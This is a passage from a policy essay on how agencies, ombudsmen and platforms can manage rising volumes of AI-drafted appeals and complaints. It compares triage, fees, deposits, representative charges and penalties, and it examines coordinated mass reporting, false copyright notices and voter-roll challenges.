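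The Financial Ombudsman Service blames the cost of living as well as AI for rising complaints. In *Complaints about adult social care rise 22% annually*, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman attributes a 10 per cent rise in complaints from people who pay for their own care to greater awareness of the right to complain. Easier online forms can also increase submissions without any AI. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 per cent, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite. Complaints to the regulators of solicitors and barristers also rose sharply, but neither those regulators nor the Legal Ombudsman could identify why, according to Legal Futures' *Legal Ombudsman receives record number of complaints*.

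If AI mainly encouraged weak complaints, the share with merit should fall. The Legal Ombudsman found poor service in 72 per cent of the complaints it investigated to an outcome in 2025/26. In immigration and asylum, accepted complaints rose by 49 per cent, and the share with evidence of poor service fell by eight percentage points. But that share comes from only about 56 investigated complaints, so the fall amounts to four or five cases.

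An agency can investigate a rise in appeals by comparing their length, subject and uphold rate before and after the rise began. The remedy depends on the cause. If appeals rose because a software update started to misread payslips, the agency should fix the software before it restricts appeals.

### A queue of 8,000 appeals

Suppose AI drafting raises the example agency's appeals from 2,000 to 8,000 a year, of which 1,200 are well founded. Those 1,200 include 700 of the 1,000 wrongly refused applicants who previously did not appeal. But the staff can still review only 3,000 appeals. If they take them in order of arrival, they correct about 450 errors, fewer than the 500 they corrected before AI drafting.

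The gains and losses fall on different people. Of the 500 who would have appealed anyway, only about 190 now get their decision corrected within the year, along with about 260 of the 700 newcomers. Many of those who lose out are probably older people who write their own letters and now wait behind thousands of machine-written ones. In the Legal Ombudsman's survey, 70 per cent of under-35s who made or considered a complaint had used AI, compared with 16 per cent of over-55s.

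The wait also gets longer every year. At the end of the first year, 5,000 appeals remain, so someone who appeals then will wait 20 months. A year later, 10,000 remain and the wait is 40 months.

Suppose the agency sorts appeals before review, and this triage doubles the share of good cases among the 3,000 that reviewers read, from 15 to 30 per cent. Reviewers would then correct about 900 errors. Moderately accurate triage would be enough to achieve this, since it would need to put three-quarters of the good appeals in the priority pile but could let in about 31 per cent of the groundless ones.

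### Comparing the defences

An agency can't manage its workload by rejecting machine-written appeals, because staff couldn't identify them reliably even where the law allowed rejection. Shakespeare Martineau's *AI-Generated Complaints* (2026), a law firm's advice to universities, also warns that detection tools may treat multilingual, disabled or neurodivergent people unfairly. Five other measures deal with the workload, whether a person or a machine wrote the appeal. The times below are rough estimates for an agency of this size.

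| Measure | Time and cost | Who it may shut out | How an adversary adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured form | Months to design, cheap to run | People whose problem has no box, or who can't use online forms | An AI agent ticks every ground that might apply |
| Length limit | Days, almost free | People with complicated cases | Moves the argument into attachments or splits it between appeals |
| Verified identity | Months if a national system exists, years if not | People without the right documents or a smartphone | Recruits real applicants or forges documents |
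| Batching identical appeals | Weeks, plus a careful decision on each shared argument | People whose facts differ from the test case | Rewords appeals to avoid a losing batch, or copies a winning one |
| AI-assisted triage | Months, plus regular checks | People with unusual or poorly documented cases | Imitates whatever moves an appeal up the queue |

#### Structured forms

A good form starts with the facts listed in the refusal letter. The applicant marks any that are wrong, attaches evidence, and can add anything else in a box. When the pensioner marks that their record shows four bank accounts instead of two, a clerk can check it against the bank register without a full review.

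If 2,000 of the 8,000 appeals dispute a single recorded fact, and checking it takes a fifth as long as a full review, those appeals take as long as 400 full reviews. That leaves 2,600 reviews for the other 6,000 appeals. If 15 per cent of appeals in both groups are well founded, the agency corrects about 690 errors without judging anyone's case by its wording. The Financial Ombudsman Service is planning a related registration stage, to check that a complaint is within its powers and ready to investigate before a caseworker receives it.

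Forms also make automated filing easier, because a software agent can fill in boxes faster than a person. The agency can require applicants to explain briefly what is wrong under each ground, which takes an honest applicant little effort and makes unsupported grounds easier to dismiss. It should offer the same questions by telephone and on paper.

#### Length limits

Review capacity depends on staff hours. If machine-written appeals take 50% longer to review, staff can review only 2,000 a year and, if they take them in order of arrival, correct only 300 errors. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* describes replies of more than 200 pages to a six-page provisional decision.

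Barnet Council, in London, may ask people to resubmit a shorter, clearer version of a complaint before it begins work, according to its *Using AI to help you with your complaint*. An agency could limit the argument in an appeal to 500 words and leave the evidence unlimited. It should keep the original filing date when it returns an appeal for shortening, so that people don't miss the deadline. The limit would reduce reading time but not the number of appeals, because a chatbot can easily shorten an appeal to fit.

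#### Verified identity

Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity for the most exposed services, because it allows automatic limits on how often each person can file. Digital identity would do little for the example agency, because its 8,000 appeals come from 8,000 refused applicants whom it has already identified and who are each entitled to appeal. Identity checks would catch impostors and duplicates, but they are more useful for services such as public consultations, where one person can pose as thousands of people.

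AI-made identity documents can also make identity checks less reliable. In its November guidance on requests for personal data, the ICO tells organisations to watch for such documents, according to the National Law Review. Checking a person against an official register is safer than inspecting a scan of a passport.

#### Batching

When many appeals raise the same argument, the agency can decide it once and apply the answer to all of them. Suppose 1,000 applicants argue that the system misreads fortnightly payslips. If they are right, the agency can correct the calculation and rerun their cases, as well as the cases of people paid fortnightly who never appealed.

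Rejecting a batch of appeals is riskier. Schmitz and colleagues found that some authorities in Germany and Japan dismissed groups of consultation responses together. Repeated copies of one argument add little to a consultation, but each benefit appeal concerns a different set of facts. The agency therefore has to group appeals by the issue they raise and let each person show why her case differs. Grouping by wording would be a mistake, because a chatbot may give unrelated appeals similar wording, and a broker can use one to phrase the same argument in a hundred ways.

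#### AI-assisted triage

Governments introduced AI tools in 21 of Schmitz and colleagues' cases, mostly for a single step such as analysing public comments. The researchers did not measure how well these tools worked. A program used for appeals would give people with the best chatbots an advantage if it favoured fluent writing. It should instead look for conflicts between the agency's records and outside records, such as a tax file, and for new documents that someone other than the applicant can confirm.

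Brokers will still try to imitate the signals. Suppose they make 3,000 of the 6,800 groundless appeals look enough like good ones that the triage marks three-quarters of those 3,000 as promising. The priority pile grows to about 4,300 appeals, of which reviewers can read 3,000. They correct about 620 errors instead of 900, which is still more than the 450 they would have corrected by reading appeals in order of arrival.

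If reviewers read only the appeals the program recommends, the agency won't notice this decline, or a fault that makes the program pass over a whole group of applicants. The agency could reserve 300 of the 3,000 reviews for appeals drawn at random from those the program doesn't recommend. At the original accuracy, this would mean roughly 70 fewer corrections a year, but the agency would learn how many good appeals the program is missing and, over time, which kinds.

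Triage should decide only the order in which people read the appeals. If nobody ever reads the low-ranked ones, those applicants have in effect received a second automated rejection instead of a review. Of the 5,000 appeals that remain after a year of triage, about 300 are well founded. At an assumed €200 per review, reading them all would cost €1 million, or about €3,300 for each error corrected. That equals about 22 months of a €150 monthly rent supplement.

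The agency therefore needs more reviewers as well as a better queue. Recruiting and training reviewers takes time, so it has to plan before a surge. Schmitz and colleagues expect unprepared governments to fall back on restrictions such as fees, which are often the only measures they can introduce quickly enough. The Financial Ombudsman Service has already budgeted for 273,100 new complaints in 2027–28, 19 per cent more than it expects this year, and aims to resolve 290,000.

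## Setting fees, deposits and limits on challenges

Friction is the money, time or effort it takes to bring a challenge, such as a fee, a long form or a trip to an office. Whether it helps depends on who gives up. If people with groundless challenges drop out, reviewers reach more of the good cases. But if people drop out because they are poor or unsure of their rights, the agency saves money by leaving its own errors in place.

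### Why friction might screen out weak claims

*Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) argues that making a benefit harder to claim can help the people it is meant for. A government can't observe need directly, so some people who need little help will claim it. Suppose a benefit is worth 100 units of wellbeing to one applicant and 10 to another. If applying reduces each person's wellbeing by 11 units, the second won't apply, but the first still gains 89. Nichols and Zeckhauser call such a burden an ordeal, because its only purpose is to sort people.

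The first applicant has still lost 11 units, so she has to gain something from the sorting. In the paper's main example, the gain is a larger benefit payment. One person can earn twice as much per hour as another, and the government wants to help the low earner without tempting the high earner to work less and pose as a low earner. If the low earner can work as much as she likes, the government can pay her 1.25 without creating that temptation. If it limits her earnings to 3.6, when she would rather earn over 4, posing becomes less attractive and the payment can rise to 1.575. The larger payment leaves her better off despite the limit. In an appeals channel, the gain would have to be a quicker review.

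Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that such restrictions must burden impostors substantially more than the intended recipients. This is hard to arrange for appeals, because a refused applicant weighs the effort of appealing against what she might win and how likely she thinks she is to win it. Making appeals harder therefore tends to deter the people who are least confident. The pensioner whose record wrongly shows four bank accounts may think her case is hopeless if the refusal letter doesn't mention the accounts, while a broker's client with no case may be very confident of winning.

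According to *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*, theory alone can't predict who will give up when applying takes time, because an hour spent applying costs a rich person more in lost earnings but may hurt a poor person more. The paper reports an experiment in 400 Indonesian villages with a cash programme that normally enrolled households automatically if they passed a test of their possessions. When people had to apply first, the programme reached poorer households, because better-off families expected to fail the test and many didn't apply. Making the application more burdensome brought no further improvement. Requiring a little effort can therefore help when people have a fair idea of their chances.

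### Who gave up when offices closed

American evidence is less encouraging. The Social Security Administration's field offices help people apply for disability benefits but don't make the medical decisions. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas whose office closed several years later. Closures reduced applications by 10 per cent and the number of recipients by 16 per cent.

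If friction had mainly removed weak claims, the number of recipients would have fallen by a smaller percentage than the number of applications. Suppose 100 people used to apply in one area and 50 of them qualified. After the closure, 90 apply and 42 qualify, so eight of the ten missing applicants would have received benefits.

Applications fell by 34 per cent among people with medium-severity disabilities and 17 per cent among those with high-severity ones, but by less than 5 per cent in both the mildest and the most severe groups, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre at the University of Chicago. They fell by 14 per cent among people who had not finished high school and 5 per cent among college graduates. Crowding at the remaining offices caused more than half of the fall, and the longer journey caused only 4 per cent of it. An agency that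 lets its queue grow therefore makes applying harder, even if it never decides to.

Deshpande and Li estimate that the 118 closures cost society 5.4 times what they saved the government. If only people with severe disabilities are considered deserving of the benefit, the estimate becomes a net gain. The study also concerns first applications, and people who have already been refused may respond differently.

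### Fees in employment tribunals

Britain tried charging workers to bring claims against their employers. Employment tribunals, which hear these claims, were free until 29 July 2013, when the government introduced fees to recover costs, deter weak claims and encourage settlements. A worker whose case went to a hearing had to pay a total of £390 for a claim of unpaid wages, or £1,200 for unfair dismissal or discrimination. Employment Cases Update's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor [2017] UKSC 51* (2017) reproduces the Supreme Court's summary of the case that the trade union UNISON brought against these fees.

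In its more pessimistic forecast, the government predicted that each £100 of fees would reduce claims by 5 per cent, which implies a fall of about 20 per cent for claims with a £390 fee. Tribunals actually accepted 66 to 70 per cent fewer claims overall. In its review, the Ministry of Justice estimated that the improving economy would have reduced claims by only about 8 per cent.

The proportion of claims that succeeded fell after the fees came in, so weak claims were not the first to disappear. The government accepted that it had no basis for concluding that only stronger cases were going ahead. Small claims disappeared faster than large ones. The share of successful race discrimination claims that led to awards below £3,000 fell from 34 per cent before the fees to 8 per cent three years later, and the median award rose from £4,831 to £13,760.

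A worker owed £500 could sensibly drop an excellent case if bringing it meant paying a £390 fee. If she won, she would normally be owed the fee as well, but she would recover it only if her employer paid. A government study found that, even after enforcement action, about half of successful claimants received the full sum and a third received nothing. If the rest received half, a worker who won could expect to collect about £510 of the £890 due for her wages and fee. She would therefore need a 77 per cent chance of winning to break even. *The many not the few*, an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, credits the research behind this argument to the legal academic Jeremias Prassl and the economist Abi Adams.

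Fee waivers did not solve the problem. The government had predicted that 77 per cent of claimants would get a full or partial waiver, but even by 2016 only about 29 per cent did. A separate power to waive fees in exceptional circumstances was used 31 times in a year with 86,130 individual claims. The fee was also meant to encourage settlement, but some employers put off negotiating to see whether the worker would pay it.

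In July 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the fees. It accepted the government's aims but held that fees are unlawful if they create a real risk of effectively preventing access to justice. People must be able to pay them without giving up an acceptable standard of living, and even an affordable fee can prevent access to justice if it makes a claim pointless. The court also found that the government had not shown less burdensome fees would have been less effective, and that the £1,200 fee indirectly discriminated against women.

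The example agency could run into the same problem. With 8,000 appeals, 1,200 of them well founded, its 3,000 reviews a year correct 450 errors. If a fee deters half of the well-founded appeals and half of the groundless ones, 4,000 appeals remain, 600 of them well founded, and the agency still corrects 450 errors. If the fee deters 70 per cent of both, as it might, judging by the tribunal figures, the agency can review every remaining appeal but corrects only 360 errors, because 840 well-founded appeals are never made.

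### The Financial Ombudsman's charge on representatives

The Financial Ombudsman Service charges claims management companies and law firms, but not consumers, for bringing complaints. These firms represent consumers, usually for a share of any compensation. Between April and December 2024, they brought about 47 per cent of the ombudsman's cases. They won 26 per cent of those cases, compared with 38 per cent for consumers who complained directly (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2025).

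From April 2025 a representative paid £250 for each case after the first ten in a year and received a £175 credit if the consumer won. Consumers could still complain for free, alone or with help from a charity, friend or relative. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives* (2026) compares the first year with the one before:

| Measure | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
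| Cases from representatives | 85,230 | 7,117 |
| Cases directly from consumers | 156,533 | 178,215 |
| Uphold rate, represented cases | 25% | 37% (April to December) |
| Uphold rate, direct cases | 35% | 30% (April to December) |
| Represented cases abandoned | 19% | 1% |

Representatives brought about 78,000 fewer cases, while direct cases rose by 14 per cent, or almost 22,000. Only 43 representatives paid anything, because the other 443 stayed within the free allowance.

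At the same time, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, had paused the handling of complaints about car loan commission while it planned a compensation scheme. The table leaves out these complaints, but the pause may have affected representatives' other work if they depended on income from them. Quarterly figures that include these complaints don't show the effect of the charge alone. Legal Futures' *Lawyers making “fewer but better” complaints to FOS* (2026) reports that represented cases fell from 29,300 in the last quarter of 2024 to 2,100 a year later. Over the same period, complaints about car loan commission from all sources fell by 14,000, which could account for up to half of the drop in represented cases. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service, the biggest change in the previous quarter was in complaints about unaffordable lending, which fell from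 24,900 to 4,500.

Unfinished cases also make the comparison less certain. In May 2026, 38 per cent of the represented cases from 2025/26 were still open, compared with 2 per cent of those from the year before, and some of these open cases could still be withdrawn or abandoned. Among closed cases, the share that representatives abandoned fell from 19 per cent to 1 per cent, but the share they withdrew stayed at 14 per cent.

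The ombudsman concludes that quality improved and access to justice did not fall. Its surveys give some support. The share of its users from lower social grades rose from 41 to 49 per cent. However, each figure comes from only about 450 people, and a survey of users leaves out anyone who gave up.

The uphold rate could also have risen while fewer people got redress. If the published rates applied to every case, represented consumers would have won about 21,300 cases in the first year and 2,600 in the second. Direct complainants would have won about 54,800 and then 53,500, so their extra complaints wouldn't have made up the difference. The true figures will differ, because many cases are still open and the mix of complaints has changed. Some banks may also have settled earlier, although representatives disagreed about whether this had happened. Fewer withdrawals and abandonments can account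 for about 27,000 of the missing cases. It matters a lot how many of the consumers in the remaining 51,000 or so had a valid complaint and took it no further.

### Why strong small claims disappear

Suppose a representative earns *S* from a client who wins and nothing from one who loses. In the first year of the charge, she paid £250 at the start and got £175 back on success. If her chance of winning is *p* and she has no other costs, she breaks even when

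*p*(*S* + 175) − 250 = 0, or *p* = 250/(*S* + 175)

If she takes a quarter of the compensation, a £4,000 claim earns her £1,000 and is worth bringing with a 21 per cent chance of success. An £800 claim earns her £200 and needs a 67 per cent chance. She would therefore bring a £4,000 claim that will probably fail and drop an £800 claim that will probably succeed. If *S* is below £75, she loses money even when she is certain to win.

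If each case also takes £100 of staff time, her thresholds rise to 30 per cent for the larger claim and 93 per cent for the smaller one. A drafting tool that reduces this cost brings the thresholds back towards 21 and 67 per cent, but no lower, because she still pays the charge. A charge can therefore deter machine-written cases that would otherwise cost almost nothing to send. Representatives told the ombudsman that they had become more cautious and often dropped lower-value cases, which fits the formula.

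According to the Financial Ombudsman Service, representatives have since April 2026 paid when a case closes instead of when it starts, although the largest pay quarterly in advance. The charge is £260 if the firm wins and £80 if the consumer does. The break-even chance of winning becomes 260/(*S* + 180), or 22 per cent for the £4,000 claim and 68 per cent for the £800 one. The change helps representatives manage their cash but hardly alters which cases are worth bringing. Many financial firms wanted the charge raised to the £680 they pay themselves. With no refund, that would require a 68 per cent chance of winning even for the £4,000 claim, and no representative could profitably bring the £800 one.

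A charge could treat small and large claims alike if it rose in proportion to the amount at stake. Suppose the representative pays nothing when she wins and, when she loses, a quarter of what she would have earned by winning. She would risk £50 on the smaller claim and £250 on the larger, and would need a 20 per cent chance of winning to break even on either. County courts already charge less for small claims than for large ones. A claim without a cash value, such as a request to correct a record, would need a separate low charge.

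The ombudsman's charge seems to have worked better than the tribunal fees, probably in large part because of who pays. A company that brings thousands of complaints can learn which ones win and make up for an unlucky loss elsewhere, while a sacked worker usually has one case and little idea of her chances. The ombudsman also pays refunds directly, whereas a worker had to recover her fee from an employer who might not pay.

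The charge doesn't restrain consumers who write their own complaints with a chatbot. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FOS final plans and budget for 2026/27* (2026), the ombudsman received nearly 306,000 complaints in 2024/25 and about 210,000 in 2025/26, but expects the number to rise in 2026/27. Representatives could also draft complaints for clients to file in their own names, which may explain some of the extra direct cases.

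### Deposits and nominal fees

A deposit requires people with good cases to find the money first and be confident enough to risk it, although it looks fairer than a fee because the agency returns it if they win.

The rent supplement is €150 a month, or €1,800 a year. An applicant who would lose a deposit of *D* if her appeal failed breaks even when her chance of success is *D*/(1,800 + *D*). A deposit of about €95 deters anyone who thinks her chance is below 5 per cent. The agency would have to ask for €600 to deter people who think theirs is below 25 per cent. The pensioner in the earlier example has an income of €1,240 and pays €640 in rent, so the deposit would take all the money she has left for the month. She might then wait a year or more to get it back.

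The tribunals have a more careful kind of deposit, which the Supreme Court's ruling did not affect. A judge who thinks an argument has little reasonable prospect of success can order the person making it to deposit up to £1,000 before continuing, after asking what they can afford. They get the money back unless they lose for substantially the reasons the judge gave. This deters people whose cases look weak to a judge who has read them, rather than everyone who is short of cash. But the judge has to read the case first, so the deposit saves time only at the hearing.

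Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act puts nearly all the cost of a challenge on the platform. A user who disagrees with a platform's content decision can take it to a certified out-of-court body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform. The body must charge her nothing or only a nominal fee. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she doesn't have to reimburse the platform unless the body finds that she manifestly acted in bad faith.

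A nominal fee hardly affects a user who files one dispute, but it adds up for someone who files in bulk. At €5 each, 10,000 automated disputes would cost €50,000. Platforms, however, may have to pay for each dispute whether or not it has merit. The bodies that settle disputes depend on those payments, so they have a reason to attract disputes and perhaps to please the people who bring them.

### Penalties and orders against persistent litigants

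Penalties require no payment in advance, so they don't shut out people without savings, but they can still frighten honest appellants. Suppose the agency could impose a €2,000 penalty for an unfounded appeal, and an applicant thought there was a 1 per cent chance of getting one by mistake. On average she would lose €20, which a company would treat as an ordinary business expense. But if she couldn't pay €2,000, the risk could be enough to stop her from appealing.

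The penalty should therefore depend on how someone behaved, and losing alone should never be enough to trigger it. Employment tribunals generally make a party pay the other side's costs only if that party acted vexatiously, abusively, disruptively or otherwise unreasonably. The United States Tax Court can impose a penalty of up to $25,000 on a taxpayer who brings a case mainly for delay or takes a frivolous position. A penalty for statements the benefits agency can prove were knowingly false would deter fraud without punishing weak arguments. If a broker invented the statement, the broker should pay. The agency would need to check who controls the broker's company, because a company with no assets can close instead of paying.

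Courts can also restrict individuals who keep bringing hopeless cases. In England and Wales, the Attorney General can ask the High Court for an order against someone who has habitually and persistently brought vexatious proceedings without reasonable grounds. That person then needs the High Court's permission to start a case, which protects opponents from having to answer every claim but still allows the person to sue if they are wronged. These orders are much less effective against an organiser who uses a different client or company each time. By the time a court has enough evidence for an order, a program could have filed thousands of claims for other people.

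An ombudsman can instead dismiss cases by type. *FOS Confirms Next Phase Of Redress System Reforms* (Mondaq, 2026) describes new grounds for dismissal that the Financial Ombudsman Service finalised in August 2026. One allows dismissal for compelling reasons, for example if the complainant has suffered no financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. The service considered requiring the financial loss to be material but decided against it, so a case involving any financial loss, however small, falls outside that example. This protects the small claims that a flat charge would discourage.

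### Challenges that a successful challenger keeps

Major League Baseball limits challenges without charging for them. In the automated ball-strike system it introduced for the 2026 season, a human umpire calls each pitch, and cameras check the call if the batter, pitcher or catcher objects. Each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

If a team wins a share *p* of its challenges, it can make an average of 2/(1 − *p*) challenges before it runs out. A team that is right half the time gets four, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time gets ten, provided there are enough pitches to dispute. A team that objects at random and wins one time in ten gets slightly more than two. In a 2025 spring training trial, players won about 52 per cent of their challenges. The limit rewards good judgement, and a rich team can't buy more challenges than a poor one.

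The ombudsman's new free allowance for representatives has a similar effect. The Financial Ombudsman Service replaced the ten free cases with an allowance worth £2,000, according to its *Plans and Budget 2026/27*. At the new rates, that covers seven lost cases or 25 won ones, so a small firm that chooses its cases well can bring far more without paying.

Baseball has advantages that most public agencies lack. Cameras settle a dispute in seconds and are reliable enough for both teams to accept the result. If an agency's human reviewers wrongly reject one good appeal in ten, an honest person can lose part of her allowance of challenges through the agency's mistake. A baseball team can also save its challenges for the calls that matter most and still win if minor errors stand, while a refused applicant often has only one decision to challenge.

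An allowance therefore suits repeated challenges better than first appeals. The agency could hear everyone's first appeal, then limit each person to two unsuccessful requests a year to reopen a closed case. Someone with new evidence each time could continue as long as her requests succeeded, but a person who resubmitted the same argument would have to stop after two attempts.

### What money can buy

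The worst rule for an agency is one that stops poor people with good cases but lets through rich people with bad ones. Flat fees come close to this, because €95 is much harder for a pensioner to pay than for a company.

| Design | Effect on a poor person with a good case | Effect on a well-funded adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | May be unable to pay, or may drop a small claim | Treats it as a business expense |
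| Refundable deposit | Needs spare cash and confidence | Loses money on weak cases, unless delay or information is worth more |
| Charge on commercial representatives | Can appeal alone for free, but may lose a helper | Drops unprofitable cases, or has clients file them personally |
| Penalty for proven falsehoods | Has little to fear if the agency must prove the lie | Takes care, unless an empty company would bear the penalty |
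| Permission order | Not affected unless she files repeatedly | Finds new people to file |
| Allowance kept on success | Rarely reaches the limit | Has to win or recruit more identities |

A fixed charge deters an adversary only if it exceeds what the challenge is worth to them, which may be much more than the sum in dispute. A broker might file 50 test appeals to learn how reviewers decide, forfeiting a €600 deposit on each. That would cost €30,000, but selling the findings to 200 clients for €300 each would bring in €60,000. LBC's *Weaknesses and poor practices found in the claims management market, says FCA* reports that companies handling car loan claims spent on average 18 times as much on marketing as on the staff who worked on the claims. A company with that kind of budget can pay a charge that a charity could not afford.

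If a company doesn't have to pay a €10 million penalty until its appeal ends, a year's delay at 5 per cent interest is worth €500,000, and no ordinary appeal fee will affect its decision to appeal. Charging interest on the unpaid penalty removes that gain and costs a company nothing if it wins. The agency shouldn't apply the same rule to a tenant who keeps receiving her rent supplement during an appeal, because she has spent the money on rent and earned no interest on it.

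The agency would do best to charge applicants no fee or deposit for the 8,000 appeals, and to charge commercial representatives only when they lose, in proportion to what they earn. Suppose brokers file 3,000 of the appeals, 300 of them well founded, and the charge leads them to drop 2,000 groundless cases and 100 good ones. Reviewers would then face 5,900 appeals and correct about 560 errors, compared with 450 before. They would correct 600 if the agency wrote to the 100 clients with good cases and those clients appealed for themselves. To reach them, the agency has to make brokers report every client they drop, and it should write to all 2,100, since it can't yet know which of them are right.

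## Handling coordinated mass reports and challenges

Fees and allowances limit each challenger separately, so they do little against 300 people who each send a single free report about the same person. Platforms, benefits agencies and election offices accept reports about other people because they can't find every harmful post, false claim or outdated registration themselves. An automatic rule, such as hiding a post after 50 reports, protects people quickly when staff are busy. But anyone who can gather 50 accounts can hide a post that breaks no rule. Its author has to appeal, and the people who reported it usually lose nothing if the appeal succeeds.

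The example agency could make the same mistake with a fraud tip line. If it suspends the rent supplement whenever ten people accuse a claimant of hiding income, a landlord who wants a tenant to leave could get the tenant's supplement suspended by recruiting nine other people to make the accusation.

### Reports as a weapon against critics

In December 2021 Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam for mass reporting. Gleicher (2021), in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report*, says the network falsely reported activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government to get them removed from Facebook. It sent hundreds of complaints against its targets, and thousands in some cases. Most came from real people's accounts or duplicates of them, so searching only for fake accounts would have missed many. According to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s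 government*, some operators also set up accounts in a target's name and then reported the real account as the fake. In 2023 the opposition group Viet Tan was still asking Facebook's human rights team to reverse automated decisions after mass reports, according to Global Voices' *How Vietnam’s state trolls are undermining free speech and democracy* (2023).

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a newer campaign from the operators' side. OpenAI banned a user it linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had used ChatGPT to edit progress reports on operations against dissidents. One target was Hui Bo, who posts on X. According to the user, operators left abusive comments under his posts, provoked him into arguing back, and then reported his replies thousands of times. They also created dozens of lookalike accounts so that people searching for him would find those instead.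 OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had reported his replies. But when it checked on 29 November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and the lookalikes appeared in search results.

Some of Hui's replies may have broken X's rules. If so, a reviewer who saw only the replies would have upheld accurate reports and completed the attack, so reviewers need to see the whole exchange. They also need to check the evidence, because the user mentioned supporting false reports with AI-generated screenshots.

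Attackers may not need many accounts. Dismislab's *Send. Unsent. Suspended* investigated the cases of five Bangladeshi journalists and activists whose Facebook accounts Meta suspended on 21 and 22 May 2026, shortly after strangers messaged them. Dismislab suspects that the strangers planted prohibited material in the conversations and reported them. It could not prove this, and Meta did not answer its questions. One journalist, Zyma Islam, lost her account again on 30 June after another message from the same profile, and recovered it on 10 July. If Dismislab is right, raising the number of reports needed for a suspension would not have helped, because the planted material made a single report look convincing.

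### False copyright notices

Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a website host or search engine avoids liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material after receiving a notice in the proper form. This gives companies a reason to act on a single notice, because they may have to pay damages if they ignore a valid one but risk very little if they obey a false one in good faith.

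Google's *Complaint* (2023) accused two men in Vietnam of using at least 65 accounts to send false takedown notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, mainly those of rival T-shirt sellers. Google suspected them of targeting half a million more. Google receives requests to remove more than 600 million addresses a year, and often has to rely on the sender's word. The men allegedly claimed to represent Amazon and Elon Musk, and sometimes gave their company's name as "TESTTT". Between August and December 2022, they targeted more than 35,000 addresses belonging to one Google customer, which lost over $5 million in revenue.

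The men never appeared in court, so in September 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted a default judgment in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), and nobody tested Google's figures at trial. The injunction bars the men from sending false notices or opening new Google accounts, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*. It may be hard to enforce against people abroad who gave false names.

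The DMCA makes people who knowingly send false notices liable for damages, but Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) says this penalty "has no real teeth". In one successful case described by the law firm Finnegan, a court awarded $960 for a blogger's lost time, $1,860 for his host's staff time, and $22,264 for legal fees. Few bloggers would sue if the legal fees were about 23 times their own loss.

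The target of a false notice can send the host a counter-notice. The host must then restore the material within 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant sues. But the counter-notice must include the target's name and address, which the host passes to the complainant. This may deter a dissident more than a T-shirt seller. Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists’ pages through false copyright claims* (2026) describes how someone threatened to have an activist page taken down unless it removed certain posts. The page then received false claims against about seven posts in two days, and Meta removed the posts and suspended the page.

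Few uploaders dispute copyright claims. YouTube's automatic matching system made 722 million claims in the first half of 2021, according to the company's transparency report. Uploaders disputed about 0.5 per cent of them and won 60 per cent of those disputes. People with strong cases are more likely to object, so the undisputed claims were probably more accurate than the disputed ones. Still, if only 1 per cent of the undisputed claims were wrong, that would be over 7 million mistakes, about three times as many as the disputes corrected.

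### Mass challenges to voter registrations

In many American states, one voter can challenge another's right to be on the electoral roll. Georgia's 2021 election law explicitly allows a voter to challenge any number of people. By mid-2023, the news organisation ProPublica had counted close to 100,000 challenges since the law passed, and six people had filed about 89,000 of them. Challengers often compare the roll with other lists, such as the postal service's record of mail-forwarding requests. A matched voter may have moved away for good, but she may also be a student or soldier who is temporarily away, or share a name with someone who moved. Schmitz and colleagues classify such challenges as a case where submissions have become both more numerous and more complex.

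Each voter usually faces only one challenge, so the danger comes from the total number the county must review. If a county receives 10,000 challenges and spends five minutes on each, the reviews take 833 hours, or about five months of one clerk's time. Shortly before an election, county officials will be tempted to approve or reject all the challenges together.

Federal law limits how a county may act on mass challenges to voter registrations. Under the National Voter Registration Act of 1993, officials generally cannot remove a voter for moving unless she confirms the move in writing, or fails to answer a notice and then doesn't vote in two federal general elections. They must also finish systematic removal programmes at least 90 days before a federal election. Removals after an individual inquiry can continue past that deadline, so it matters whether thousands of private challenges from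 one list count as systematic. A federal judge thought such challenges probably did when she restrained two Georgia counties shortly before the January 2021 Senate run-offs.

Georgia amended its law in 2024 so that a match with the postal list is no longer enough by itself to sustain a challenge, and counties must postpone challenges that arrive within 45 days of an election. Challengers still risk little. In January 2024 a federal judge held that True the Vote, a group that had announced challenges to more than 364,000 Georgia voters, had not violated the ban on voter intimidation, though he found its list unreliable. The plaintiffs appealed.

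### Why counting reports fails

The number of reports depends partly on how many people saw something. Fifty reports from a million viewers mean that one viewer in 20,000 objected, while fifty from 500 viewers mean that one in ten did. Dividing the number of reports by the audience size corrects for this, but it doesn't solve the larger problem that the reports may all repeat the same mistake.

Treat each report as a measurement of whether the target broke a rule, with an error whose variance (its average squared size) is σ². Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two reports. It is 0 if one person's mistake says nothing about another's, and 1 if everyone always makes the same mistake. The average of *n* reports then has an error variance of

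σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*

The average of *m* independent reports has an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent reports:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Reports received | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 200 | 67 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 2.0 |

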